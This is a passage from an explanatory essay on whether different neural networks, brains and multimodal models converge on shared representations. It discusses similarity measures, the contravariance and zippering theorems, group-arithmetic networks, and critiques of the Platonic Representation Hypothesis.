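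These models still differ greatly. The highest score for any dimension was 0.54, and dimensions peculiar to one model contributed as much to its pattern of similarities as the shared ones. A model's goal also affects its scores. The models included 25 networks with the same architecture and images but different visual tasks, such as removing noise or classifying objects. The average for each group of related tasks was between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for the full set, and object and scene classification scored highest. This fits Wentworth's condition that concepts converge only when goals reward fairly general capabilities.

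The line between coarse and fine also depends on the measure. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when Gröger and colleagues corrected for known biases, agreement still increased with scale for close neighbours, but the increase largely disappeared for overall similarity. The two findings may be compatible, because an image's closest neighbours often belong to its own category.

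### What training adds, and when

The first layers of two networks can agree even before training. Both networks receive the same pixels, and an untrained first layer mostly mixes nearby pixels in a nearly linear way, so a simple transformation can align two such layers. Training hardly changes this agreement and sometimes reduces it.

Agreement in deeper layers has to be learned. Kapoor and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones and found that training raised the average Procrustes score by about 145% in the first half of the layers and about 494% in the second half. These are relative gains, which look larger when the starting score is low. For illustration, a rise from 0.30 to 0.74 is a gain of about 145% and a rise from 0.10 to 0.59 is a gain of about 490%, but the absolute gains are similar, at 0.44 and 0.49. Even so, the lower agreement in deep layers is better evidence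 of what networks learn, because part of the higher agreement in early layers comes from the architecture alone.

Networks also converge early in training. Kapoor and colleagues compared pairs of networks after each of the first ten epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training images) and found that most of the convergence had happened by the end of the first, long before accuracy peaked. They conclude that shared images, architecture and early training dynamics drive convergence more than the final solution to the task does. They take this as evidence against the contravariance principle, which holds that a hard task leaves networks little room to differ.

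This conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. One epoch, a single pass through the main training set, ImageNet, covers more than a million labelled photographs, and a network can learn a good deal about the task in that time. Kapoor and colleagues did not measure when within the first epoch the networks converged, and they acknowledge that their measures could miss later changes. But they found the same timing in networks trained without labels, so early convergence does not require labels.

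Other results suggest that further training on a task doesn't make networks more alike. In Mehrer and colleagues' experiment, agreement in the last layer was high after the first epoch, then declined as accuracy improved (the correlation between agreement and accuracy was −0.91). Agreement measured on category averages was higher but followed the same course. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) reports that runs differing only in their random seed develop markedly different internal maps early in training and keep them. Early training seems to determine both the similarities and the differences between networks.

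If image statistics cause much of the agreement in deep layers, premise 3 gains some support, since image statistics also shape edge detectors. But the statistics are different ones, because edge detectors depend on small patches, while the categories in deep layers depend on which objects appear in the training set and how they look there.

Language models do not show the steady decline in agreement with depth found in vision networks. Kapoor and colleagues compared small language models trained from different seeds and found high alignment at every depth. Alignment peaked after about 8 to 10 billion tokens (pieces of text), although the models kept getting better at predicting text up to 300 billion. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) found the most agreement between two models of different sizes in their middle layers. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that untrained language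 models were more alike (CKA score 0.864) than trained ones (0.612), so a high similarity score can partly reflect a shared architecture.

### Unfamiliar images

A concept should still apply when its instances look unusual, as when someone recognises an elephant in a sketch or a silhouette. Kapoor and colleagues tested their classifiers on 17 sets of out-of-distribution images, which differ in kind from the training photographs but show familiar categories such as bears, boats and chairs. Some sets contained sketches or silhouettes, and others had false colours, added noise, or the texture of one object on the shape of another.

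Early layers agreed about as well on these images as on ordinary photographs. Deeper layers diverged, and they diverged more on images further from the training set, even though the two networks in each comparison had the same architecture and training data.

Early layers are stable because an edge in a sketch is still an edge, and a filter applies the same calculation to any image. Their stability is therefore not evidence that concepts built on those filters will be equally stable.

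The divergence of the deep layers is harder to interpret. The networks may never have shared the concept of an elephant, only a way of grouping ordinary photographs of elephants. Or they may have stopped recognising the objects and failed in different ways. Some of the data favour the second explanation. On sets where accuracy stayed high, the deep layers also stayed aligned, and the link between accuracy and alignment grew stronger with depth. A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis could argue that more capable networks would recognise the silhouettes and continue to agree, and these experiments cannot rule that out. Under either explanation, networks that agree on familiar images may still disagree on unfamiliar ones.

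### Deep layers and higher brain areas

Comparisons with the brain seem more favourable to the idea of shared high-level concepts. Visual signals reach the cortex at V1 and pass through V2, V3 and V4 to areas that respond to objects, scenes and people. *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization* (Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla, 2025) compared brain scans of eight people viewing natural scenes with the layers of many vision models. Early visual areas best matched the shallowest layers, while an area towards the side of the brain that responds to bodies and movement best matched the deepest. Scene-selective areas lower in the brain matched a broad range of layers.

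*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec et al., 2025) reports a similar order for DINOv3, a family of vision models trained without labels. The study located brain activity with fMRI and timed it with magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields. The further an area lay from V1, the deeper its best-matching layer tended to be, with a correlation of 0.38. Deeper layers also tended to match later brain responses, with a correlation of 0.96.

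In some comparisons, deep layers match the brain better than early ones. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 594 vision models with fMRI recordings. Alignment rose with depth and was highest in roughly the last third of the layers. Even for the brain's visual areas, layers three-quarters of the way through a model scored well above those a quarter of the way through.

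These results are compatible with the decline because the two kinds of study measure different things. Kapoor and colleagues measured how strongly a layer agrees with its counterpart in another network. The brain studies mostly identify which layer of a model best matches each area, and an area has a best layer even if every match is poor. Suppose V1 correlates with early, middle and late layers at 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, while a frontal area correlates with them at 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06. The best layer is early for V1 and late for the frontal area, but the frontal area's agreement with the model is far weaker. Brain-Score, a benchmark for such comparisons, uses only the best-matching layer for each area, according to *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (2026). The exact layer is also uncertain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) found that different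 sets of brain recordings often agreed on the range of depths that predicts an area but less on the precise layer.

Comparisons between networks use exact recordings of every unit, but the networks usually share their training images and often their architecture, so they may agree more than minds with greater differences would. Comparisons with brains involve different kinds of system, but the recordings are noisy and blur together the activity of many neurons. This hides fine detail, so a good match in a higher brain area may show only that the model and the brain separate the same broad categories.

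The brain studies are more informative when researchers vary how they train the model. As Raugel and colleagues trained DINOv3, it came to resemble early visual areas first and frontal areas only after much more training. The farther an area was from V1, the longer the model took to reach half of its final match with that area (a correlation of 0.91). Networks may come to resemble one another within an epoch, but they take much longer to resemble higher brain areas.

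Raugel and colleagues also trained three versions of the model on 10 million images each, one on everyday photographs, one on satellite pictures and one on microscope images of cells. All three became more brain-like, but the version trained on everyday photographs matched the brain best, in both V1 and frontal areas. Since satellite and cell images supported a partial match in early visual areas, they think that low-level regularities common to many environments are enough for a model to start becoming brain-like. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, a network that had not been trained on any images matched V1 well. It matched the highest areas worst of the five networks, although the differences there were too small to be reliable.

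Human brains show the same decline as networks. Kapoor and colleagues compared fMRI recordings from four people who had viewed the same 1,000 images. Agreement between the recordings fell from V1 to the higher visual areas, even after they corrected for noise. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla likewise found the strongest agreement between people in V1 to V4. The people in these studies would presumably still have agreed on which pictures showed a dog, so lower agreement in higher areas is compatible with shared concepts.

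### Do networks pass through the same steps?

Two networks could reach the same categories by different routes. To sort objects by shape and colour, one might separate them by shape first and the other by colour first. In *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, Mahaut and Baroni (2026) looked for such differences in four large vision models. ViT and ConvNeXt learned to classify images. DINOv2, a predecessor of DINOv3, learned without labels, and iGPT learned to predict the next pixel.

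They measured how well closeness in one layer predicts closeness in another:

Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) × (average rank in B of each image's nearest neighbour in A)

If N, the number of images, is 10,000 and each image's nearest neighbour in A is on average its 2,000th-nearest in B, then Δ is 0.4. A value near 0 means that nearest neighbours in A are also close in B, and a value near 1 means that the neighbours in the two layers are unrelated. Δ can differ between the A-to-B and B-to-A directions, which shows when one layer contains information that the other lacks.

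Layers at similar relative depths usually predicted each other best. In the early layers of all four models, more than 48% of an image's ten nearest neighbours shared a low-level property with it, such as warm colours or rough texture, compared with about 15% by chance. In the later layers of three of the models, neighbours increasingly showed the same kind of thing, judged by the names people gave the images.

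But the two classifiers lost much of the low-level information in their late layers, while DINOv2 kept it along with the category information. As a result, DINOv2's late layers could predict the classifier ViT's layers better than ViT's layers could predict DINOv2's. iGPT was the clearest exception, because its grouping by meaning was weak throughout, peaking in the middle layers and fading before the output.

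Mahaut and Baroni attribute these differences mainly to training goals. A classifier can discard colour once it has identified a dog, but a model that must predict the next pixel needs colour through its final layers. iGPT still offers modest support for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it was not trained to recognise objects, yet some grouping by meaning appeared where it was presumably useful for predicting pixels. Its final layers also show that a system can form a category in earlier layers and then drop it when its training goal no longer requires that category.

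### What the decline means for shared concepts

Agreement between networks in early layers does not predict how much they will agree in later ones. Networks that agree closely in their first layer can share 44%, 71% or 84% of the variance near their last layer, so testing whether deep layers converge requires measuring them directly.

Those measurements do support a more limited claim, that vision networks agree on coarse categories but disagree on fine detail. The theory of natural latents would lead us to expect this. The average response to cats is like the bias of the coin in the earlier example, because either half of a large set of cat pictures gives nearly the same estimate. The position of a single picture is more like the outcome of one flip, which the other pictures do little to determine. There is reason to expect a network with limited capacity to keep the average, but no strong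 reason to expect it to place a single picture exactly where another network does.

This support comes from a narrow range of networks. They learned mostly from photographs that people chose to take, and Mahner and colleagues note that their 162 models are biased towards tasks that people find useful. Networks can also agree on the averages of categories but disagree on their boundaries. For example, two networks could place the average tree and the average shrub in the same positions and still classify a tall lilac differently. Disputes over what falls under a concept usually concern borderline cases like this.

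## Theorems on when a shared task forces shared circuits

Networks that start from different random weights may end up alike because their task has few solutions. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the computational neuroscientist Dan Yamins turned this idea into the contravariance principle. In *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021), they argue that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so two systems that solve the same hard task are likely to be similar.

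A network that has to sort real photographs into 1,000 categories has far fewer possible solutions than one that only has to tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background. Primates recognise objects in cluttered scenes, so a network that can do this too has a better chance of resembling their visual system. Cao and Yamins point out that networks trained only on labelled photographs predicted the responses of neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys better than idealised models with perfect information about each object's category did.

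Cao and Yamins define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. It follows that A can't have more solutions than B, which they accept is a tautology. But having fewer solutions doesn't necessarily make them more alike. Suppose the solutions to an easy task lie all along a line from 0 to 10, and a harder task rules out everything except 0 and 10. The two remaining solutions are as far apart as any two solutions to the easier task. Cao and Yamins describe their approach as a heuristic and don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They also allow that a structure may be widespread in nature because many species inherited it, even though other structures would have worked.

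Experiments give the principle mixed support. Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks made the activity of recurrent networks more similar across random seeds but made their weights more different. Earlier researchers had reported that networks become very similar when trained to resist tiny input changes designed to fool them, but *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality* (2025) retested this claim and found less similarity on some measures. Most of the networks that learned to track position did so without grid cells. A defender of the principle can always reply that a task was not hard enough, so the principle needs a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on how similar the solutions are.

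### Why a rectifier makes the axes matter

Yamins and Aran Nayebi propose such a measure in *Contravariance Theory* and use it to prove several theorems. They distinguish two ways in which a layer of network A can agree with a layer of network B:

- Weak alignment: an affine map (a linear map plus a constant shift) converts A's responses into B's without merging any that were distinct.
- Strong alignment: each unit in A has its own counterpart in B, with the same responses apart from a change of scale.

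Weak alignment is roughly what linear regression tests, and strong alignment is close to what the permutation score tests.

A unit in these networks adds up its weighted inputs and then applies a nonlinear function to the total. The most common choice is a rectifier, which replaces negative totals with zero. Yamins and Nayebi compare the totals before this step.

Suppose A has two units with totals z₁ and z₂, and B has the same totals rotated by 45 degrees:

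u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

The two layers are weakly aligned because a rotation is a linear map, but they are not strongly aligned. The table shows what the rectifier does to two inputs.

| Totals in A | A after the rectifier | Totals in B | B after the rectifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 0) | (0, 0) | (−0.71, −0.71) | (0, 0) |
| (0, −1) | (0, 0) | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.71, 0) |

The two inputs become identical in A but stay distinct in B. No affine map can send one point to two different points, so if B's next layer responds to the difference, A's next layer can't be weakly aligned with it. Weak alignment on both sides of a rectifier therefore rules out this kind of rotation.

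The argument applies only to units that Yamins and Nayebi call "used", meaning that the unit's total is positive for some inputs and negative for others, and the next layer gives it a nonzero weight. If u₁ were never negative, the rectifier would not change it, and if the next layer gave u₁ a weight of zero, its value would not matter. Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty at a given layer by m, the smallest number of used units with which a network of that design can solve the task.

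Yamins and Nayebi's first theorem covers two networks, A and B, that are weakly aligned at two adjacent layers. Suppose A solves the task and its used units meet some technical conditions. If the task requires at least m used units in the earlier layer, which has d units in total, then at least m/d of A's units in that layer have an exact counterpart in B. In a layer of 100 units, the guaranteed match is 80% if the task requires 80 used units, but only 5% if it requires 5. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in many real networks, because larger models keep getting better at their tasks. Measuring m/d would take experiments such as removing units and retraining.

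The theory may also explain why rotating the activity in some vision transformers made no difference to the permutation score. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running total that carries information forward, and this total doesn't go through a rectifier. Yamins and Nayebi predict that researchers will find matching units inside the layers instead.

### The zippering theorem

The first theorem assumes weak alignment at adjacent layers, and one experiment suggests that this assumption is realistic. In *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2025) trained several copies of a mouse visual cortex model without labels. The copies differed only in their starting weights and the order of the training images. The researchers then used linear regression to predict one copy's responses from another's.

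Before the nonlinear step, the predictions were good at every layer. After it, they were only moderate, especially in the middle layers, but the copies agreed closely again before the next nonlinear step. Thobani and colleagues call this pattern zippering. Most of the disagreement came from the nonlinear function. When the researchers undid that function, applied a linear map and reapplied the function, their predictions were nearly as good as those of a seven-layer network trained on a million response patterns. A similarity score therefore depends on whether researchers measure before or after the nonlinear step.

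Yamins and Nayebi prove that, under certain conditions, agreement at the output forces agreement at every earlier layer. The proof is an induction that runs backwards through the network:

1. Assume that the two networks are weakly aligned at a late layer, such as the output. After the affine map, each unit there computes the same function in both networks.
2. Each network builds that function from the layer before, as a constant plus a weighted sum of nonlinear terms. The two sums must be equal: b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ) = b′ + Σ v′ᵢ φ(g′ᵢ). Here φ is the nonlinear function, and gⱼ and g′ᵢ are the totals of the units in the earlier layer.
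3. If neither sum contains redundant units, the sums are almost never equal unless their terms match one for one. The earlier layers are therefore strongly aligned.
4. Strong alignment implies weak alignment, so the earlier layer can take the place of the late one in step 1.

Step 3 relies on two assumptions, minimality and genericity. A layer is minimal if none of its units is redundant. Without minimality, two networks can produce the same output from different units. For example, any number t equals max(0, t) − max(0, −t), so a pair of rectifier units with opposite inputs can pass a signal through unchanged. One network could send z₁ + z₂ through a single pair, while another sends z₁ and z₂ through separate pairs and adds them afterwards.

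Genericity means that the weights lie outside a set of exceptional cases that takes up no volume in the space of all possible weights, just as a line takes up no area on a dartboard. Weights drawn evenly at random would have no chance of landing in this set, but training doesn't draw weights at random and could in principle favour the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to expect this but leave the question to future work.

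### How quickly the guarantee weakens

Real networks never agree exactly, so Yamins and Nayebi also prove a version of the theorem that allows for error. Let e be the mismatch that remains at the final layer after the affine map, and let L be the most by which a mismatch can grow with each step back. Two units count as matched if their agreement is at least θ, where 1 is perfect. If L is the same at every layer, the share of matched units k layers before the end, in a layer of d units, is at least

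1 − e² L²ᵏ / ((1 − θ)² d)

Suppose e = 0.1, L = 2, θ = 0.9 and d = 100. Then e² and (1 − θ)² are both 0.01 and cancel, so the formula reduces to 1 − 4ᵏ/100.

| Layers before the end | Guaranteed share of matched units |
|---|---|
| 1 | 96% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 36% |
| 4 | None (the formula gives −156%) |

Guaranteeing 36% ten layers back instead of three would require a final mismatch 128 times smaller. These values are only illustrative, because Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated L for real networks. If L were below 1, the guarantee would get stronger with each step back. A negative result means only that the theorem can't show that the units match, not that they differ.

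When L is above 1, the guarantee is strongest near the output and weakest near the input. Measured agreement between image classifiers follows the opposite pattern and is highest in the first layers. This suggests that networks share edge detectors more because of image statistics and architecture than because of the theorem.

### From outputs back to circuits

Under the zippering theorem, shared outputs imply shared early circuits. This doesn't support the extrapolation argument, which moves from shared early circuits to shared late concepts. Suppose an engineer copies the first three layers of one network into another and trains the remaining layers separately. One network learns to sort plants as a botanist would, and the other as a forester would. Their early circuits are identical, but they draw the line between trees and shrubs in different places. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) note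 more generally in *Not all solutions are created equal* that a network's function can change entirely in its later layers while its earlier representations stay the same.

The theorem gives shared circuits a little value as evidence. For networks that meet its conditions, a difference in early circuits would rule out agreement at the output, so finding the same circuits removes one way the networks could have disagreed. In the earlier calculation, edge detectors had a probability of 95% if concepts converge and 90% if they don't. If the theorem raised the first figure to 100%, finding edge detectors would raise the probability of shared concepts from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.90), or about 53%.

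A defender of the natural abstraction hypothesis can make better use of the theorem by arguing without edge detectors. If hard tasks force their solutions to agree, and if predicting and acting in the world is hard enough, then capable minds should agree on the intermediate variables they need, and some of those variables will be concepts. This gives an independent reason to expect concept-level convergence. It also suggests that the demands of the task could be a cause that operates at every level, as premise 3 requires.

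This argument works best for concepts that a system uses to produce some further result. If the concept is itself the output, the theorem assumes what the defender wants to prove. If a botanist and a forester classify a tall lilac differently, their outputs differ, so we can't use the theorem to infer what else they share.

### Multiple realisability

Philosophers have long argued that very different mechanisms can perform the same function, an idea known as multiple realisability. In the 1960s Hilary Putnam argued that pain can't be identical to one kind of brain state, because an octopus could be in pain even though its brain is very different from ours. Jerry Fodor later extended the point to the sciences in general. For example, an economic law about money applies to coins, banknotes and cheques, which have little in common physically. As a biological example, Braun and colleagues cite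 models of neural circuits that behave almost identically even though they are built quite differently.

If Putnam is right about multiple realisability, two minds can share a concept without sharing a circuit, so differences between their circuits would be weak evidence that their concepts differ. Multiple realisability is compatible with the zippering theorem, which compares networks built from the same kinds of unit, but it makes the theorem less relevant to minds that work in different ways.

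Even networks of the same kind can succeed at a task without their outputs agreeing in the sense the theorem requires. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) studied a family of models that includes many classifiers and language models. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input and use all their dimensions, their representations differ only by an invertible linear map. Nielsen and colleagues proved that nearly identical probabilities don't guarantee this.

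Suppose one model looks at a photograph and gives 99.98% to "cat", 0.015% to "dog" and 0.005% to "truck", while another swaps the last two figures. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, is about 0.0001. But the first model represents the cat as more like a dog than a truck, and the second does the reverse. As both models become more confident, the divergence can shrink towards zero while their representations stay just as different. Nielsen and colleagues found substantial differences of this kind between networks that classified small photographs about equally well. In experiments with synthetic data, wider networks had more similar representations.

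### Networks that learn group arithmetic

A simple kind of arithmetic shows how much networks can vary while computing the same function. The whole-hour turns of a clock face form one mathematical group, and the 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another, called S₅. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to take two members of a group and name the member that has the same effect as applying one after the other.

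They concluded that the networks use a general method with three steps:

1. Convert each of the two inputs, a and b, into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined change ab.
3. Compare this matrix with the matrix for every possible answer c. The score is highest when c equals ab.

Each group has a limited set of basic matrix systems, called irreducible representations, and a network can use any suitable selection of them. On a 12-hour clock, where the matrices are rotations, 7 + 8 = 3. A network that turns 30° per hour converts 7 and 8 into 210° and 240°, which add up to 450°. That is the same position as 90°, where the network places 3. A network that turns 150° per hour gets 2,250°, which is also the same position as 90°, and it places 3 there too. Both networks give the right answer, but the nearest neighbours of 3 are 2 and 4 in the first network and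 8 and 10 in the second.

Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups and two architectures with four random seeds each, and also trained 50 networks on S₅. They found the same general method throughout, but which representations the networks used, and how many, varied between seeds. The S₅ networks most often used two. Simpler representations were more common, but networks did not reliably learn the simplest. Chughtai and colleagues take this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks follow common principles, and against strong universality, in which they develop the same features and circuits.

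Researchers also disagree about the general method. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, analysed networks trained on S₅ and S₆ and concluded that they break the problem down using subgroups, which are smaller groups within the main one. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, partly reconciled the two accounts using structure that was missing from both. They tested their explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each network. For 45% of their S₅ networks, the proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy and took a third of the time needed to check every input. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee.

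The dispute over modular addition is similar, because some networks add two angles and others average two points on a circle. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) argues that all the architectures it examined nevertheless use the same class of geometric shapes.

Which representations a network learns depends largely on chance. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that each unit in a simplified network almost certainly settles on one irreducible representation (together with its mirror image, where it has one). In groups where order doesn't matter, such as the clock, the unit settles on whichever representation is strongest in its random starting weights, and the others fade exponentially fast. A network with enough units will still cover all the representations, so two very wide networks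 could have much the same mix of units, even though two narrow ones differ.

These networks don't contradict the zippering theorem, because it assumes that the networks are weakly aligned at the output. In the clock example, both networks give 3 the highest score, but 4 is a close second in the first network and among the lowest in the second. No affine map relates the two sets of scores, so the networks are not weakly aligned at the output, even though they share a task and have perfect accuracy.

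The results fit the natural abstraction hypothesis better than circuit-level convergence. The hypothesis predicts that different systems will learn different subsets of one discrete set of abstractions, and these networks learned representations from a discrete set. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that real tasks might have a similar set, a "periodic table" of universal features. But the set for S₅ comes from the mathematics of the group, and nobody has derived a comparable set for plants or animals.

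### Do brains and AI systems meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. However, a brain has to perform many tasks, and a circuit that is minimal for all of them together may have many neurons that any single task doesn't need. *ApproxBrain* (2026) searched a simulated walking circuit, based on a map of real neural connections, for small sets of neurons that could perform particular tasks. The sets it found for two tasks were largely different, and neither contained the other. The search may have missed smaller sets, so the result is only suggestive.

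Braun and colleagues show how freely a network's hidden activity can vary when the network isn't minimal. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units to recognise handwritten digits, then altered its hidden activity until the responses to 1,024 images, plotted together, formed a picture of two elephants. The network still assigned every training image to the same class as before.

They also found that resistance to noise in the weights was enough to push two-layer linear networks towards representations that reflect their task, while good performance on new data and resistance to noisy inputs were not. The simplest case is a signal that passes through two weights whose product must be 1. Weights of 1 and 1 work, and so do 10 and 0.1. Input noise affects both networks equally, since only the product matters. But if each weight varies slightly and independently, the output variance is roughly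 proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 2 for the first network and about 100 for the second. Connections between real neurons are noisy, so brains may be under similar pressure. In the linear networks, the representation can still rotate under this pressure, so fixing its axes would take a rectifier or something similar.

The theorems also can't explain the timing of convergence, because they compare finished solutions. Most of the agreement that Kapoor and colleagues measured arose in the first pass through the training images.

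The most serious obstacle to applying the theorems to people and AI systems is that the two may not share a final task. Natural selection shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, while developers train a language model to predict text and then to give responses that people approve of. Cao and Yamins expect systems with different tasks, constraints and resources to have different solutions. Yamins and Nayebi likewise expect much less agreement between solutions to different tasks in the same world than between solutions to one task. The theorems start from systems that already agree at the output, so they don't establish that all these tasks require a good model of the world and that this common part is hard enough to force agreement, as a defender could argue.

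## Whether large models of images and text arrive at the same representation

A model that predicts text and a model that processes photographs have different tasks and inputs, so theorems that assume a shared output don't apply to them. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the representations in such models nevertheless become more alike as the models improve. On this account, pictures and sentences are different records of the same world, and training pushes every capable model towards the same statistical model of that world. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know real things only by their shadows on a wall.

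Apart from studies of circuits, the main evidence for convergence above the sensory level is similarity between the representations in image and language models. A language model that receives no pixels has no edge detectors, so if it and an image model both represent a beagle as more similar to a poodle than to a tractor, shared edge detectors can't be the reason.

### Comparing pictures with sentences

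The comparison needs pictures with captions. Researchers give the pictures to the image model and the captions to the language model, then list the k items that each model places closest to a given item. The item's score is the share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

sᵢ = |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the sets of the k nearest neighbours of item i in models A and B. Suppose k is 2, and the image model places the beagle closest to a poodle and a fox, while the language model places it closest to the poodle and a kennel. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the beagle scores 0.5. If a tractor has the same two neighbours in both models, it scores 1, and the average for the two items is 0.75. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is this average over the whole collection.

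Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models with one another. Those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks had similar representations, while weaker models varied more. The researchers then compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, using the 10 nearest neighbours of each image or caption. The better a language model predicted text, the more neighbours it shared with the vision models.

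The highest score was only 0.16 out of a possible 1, which means the two models shared fewer than two neighbours in ten. Chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between the highest score and 1 is noise or real disagreement. More detailed captions raised the scores, so short captions account for some of the gap.

### Why the models might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three causes. The first is the number of tasks, since having to do many tasks narrows a model's options much as a hard task does in Cao and Yamins's argument. The second is capacity, because a larger model is more likely to reach the best representation, if there is one. The third is a bias towards simplicity. A very large model could fit the same data in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues expect this tendency to strengthen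 with size.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Each event in this world has exactly one picture and one sentence, and neither loses any information. A model learns to tell which observations tend to occur close together in time. The similarity it assigns to observations a and b is then, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If each occurs 1% of the time and both occur together 0.1% of the time, the ratio is 0.001/0.0001 = 10 and the similarity is about 2.3. If they were independent, it would be 0. These probabilities are the same for the pictures as for the sentences, so both models learn the same similarities. Real pictures and sentences don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues give the example of "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is easy to write and hard to photograph.

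### Correcting the scores for chance

Larger models can appear more alike just because they are larger. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) identify two reasons in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. First, CKA overstates similarity when there are few test items, and wider layers make this bias worse. Second, deeper models are more likely to match by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two 12-layer models allow 144 comparisons, while two 48-layer models allow 2,304.

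Their correction, called permutation calibration, works as follows:

1. Compute the score s for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, and find the best score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score to (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or to 0 if s is below τ.

Suppose a small pair of models scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25, and a large pair scores 0.52 with a threshold of 0.40. The calibrated scores are 0.15/0.75 and 0.12/0.60, which both equal 0.20, so calibration removes the apparent gain from size.

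Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 when similarity was measured by CKA, but stayed near 0.85 when it was measured by shared neighbours. However, the models did not agree on how far away those neighbours were. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that models converge on which things are near each other.

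*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that this correction can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA is higher in layers whose activity varies in many independent directions. When researchers calibrate the best score over all layers, the threshold depends on the layer with the highest chance level, even if a different layer produced the best match. The table shows how calibration changed the correlation between a language model's size and its best CKA score with vision models.

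| Family of language models | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues instead chose the middle or last layer in advance, the calibrated trend kept its original direction in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. The evidence is thin because two of the families contain only three model sizes each.

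Their results also weaken the case for shared neighbours. The original study clipped extreme activity values before comparing models. Without clipping, the trends in BLOOMZ's middle layer reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for shared neighbours. Because the direction of these trends depends on clipping, they are a weak basis for predicting what still larger models will do.

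### Neighbours, distances and larger collections

In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) argue that Gröger's comparison changed two things at once. Shared neighbours are a local measure that does not depend on distances, whereas CKA is global and does. To separate these two differences, they used a global measure that does not depend on distances. They built a minimum spanning tree for each model, which is the shortest set of links that joins every item in a collection, and counted the links that two models' trees had in common. This overlap increased with model ability, much as shared neighbours did.

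They then required the shared links to also have similar lengths. Under a moderately strict version, where a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight by about 60%, only 39% of the neighbour score and 35% of the tree score remained. As the requirement became stricter, the scores also rose less steeply with model ability.

But much of the spanning tree is local, because it always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of the links two models shared. Models also agreed on the remaining links, which join separate clusters, more often than chance, but this agreement has not been shown to increase with model size. The tree results therefore add little to the evidence from shared neighbours.

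The overlap also depends on the size of the collection. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with up to 15 million images and captions. With k fixed at 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew. In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a car may be any other car, because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the nearest neighbour in the vision model can be a car in the same pose, while in the language model it is a caption about the same model of car. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in the larger collections.

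When Koepke and colleagues set k to 1% of the items at every collection size, agreement between vision and language stayed stable. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at fixed k at least partly to a change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours among millions of items are much closer than the ten nearest among a thousand. The two accounts are compatible, and the models agree much more about broad neighbourhoods than about fine ones.

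Longer captions only partly close the gap between vision and language models. On ImageNet photographs, the benefit levelled off at 100 to 250 words. At that length, agreement on the full ordering of similarities reached 51–58% of the level found between vision models. Within single categories it reached 77–85%, so disagreement over details within shared categories is not the whole difference between vision and language.

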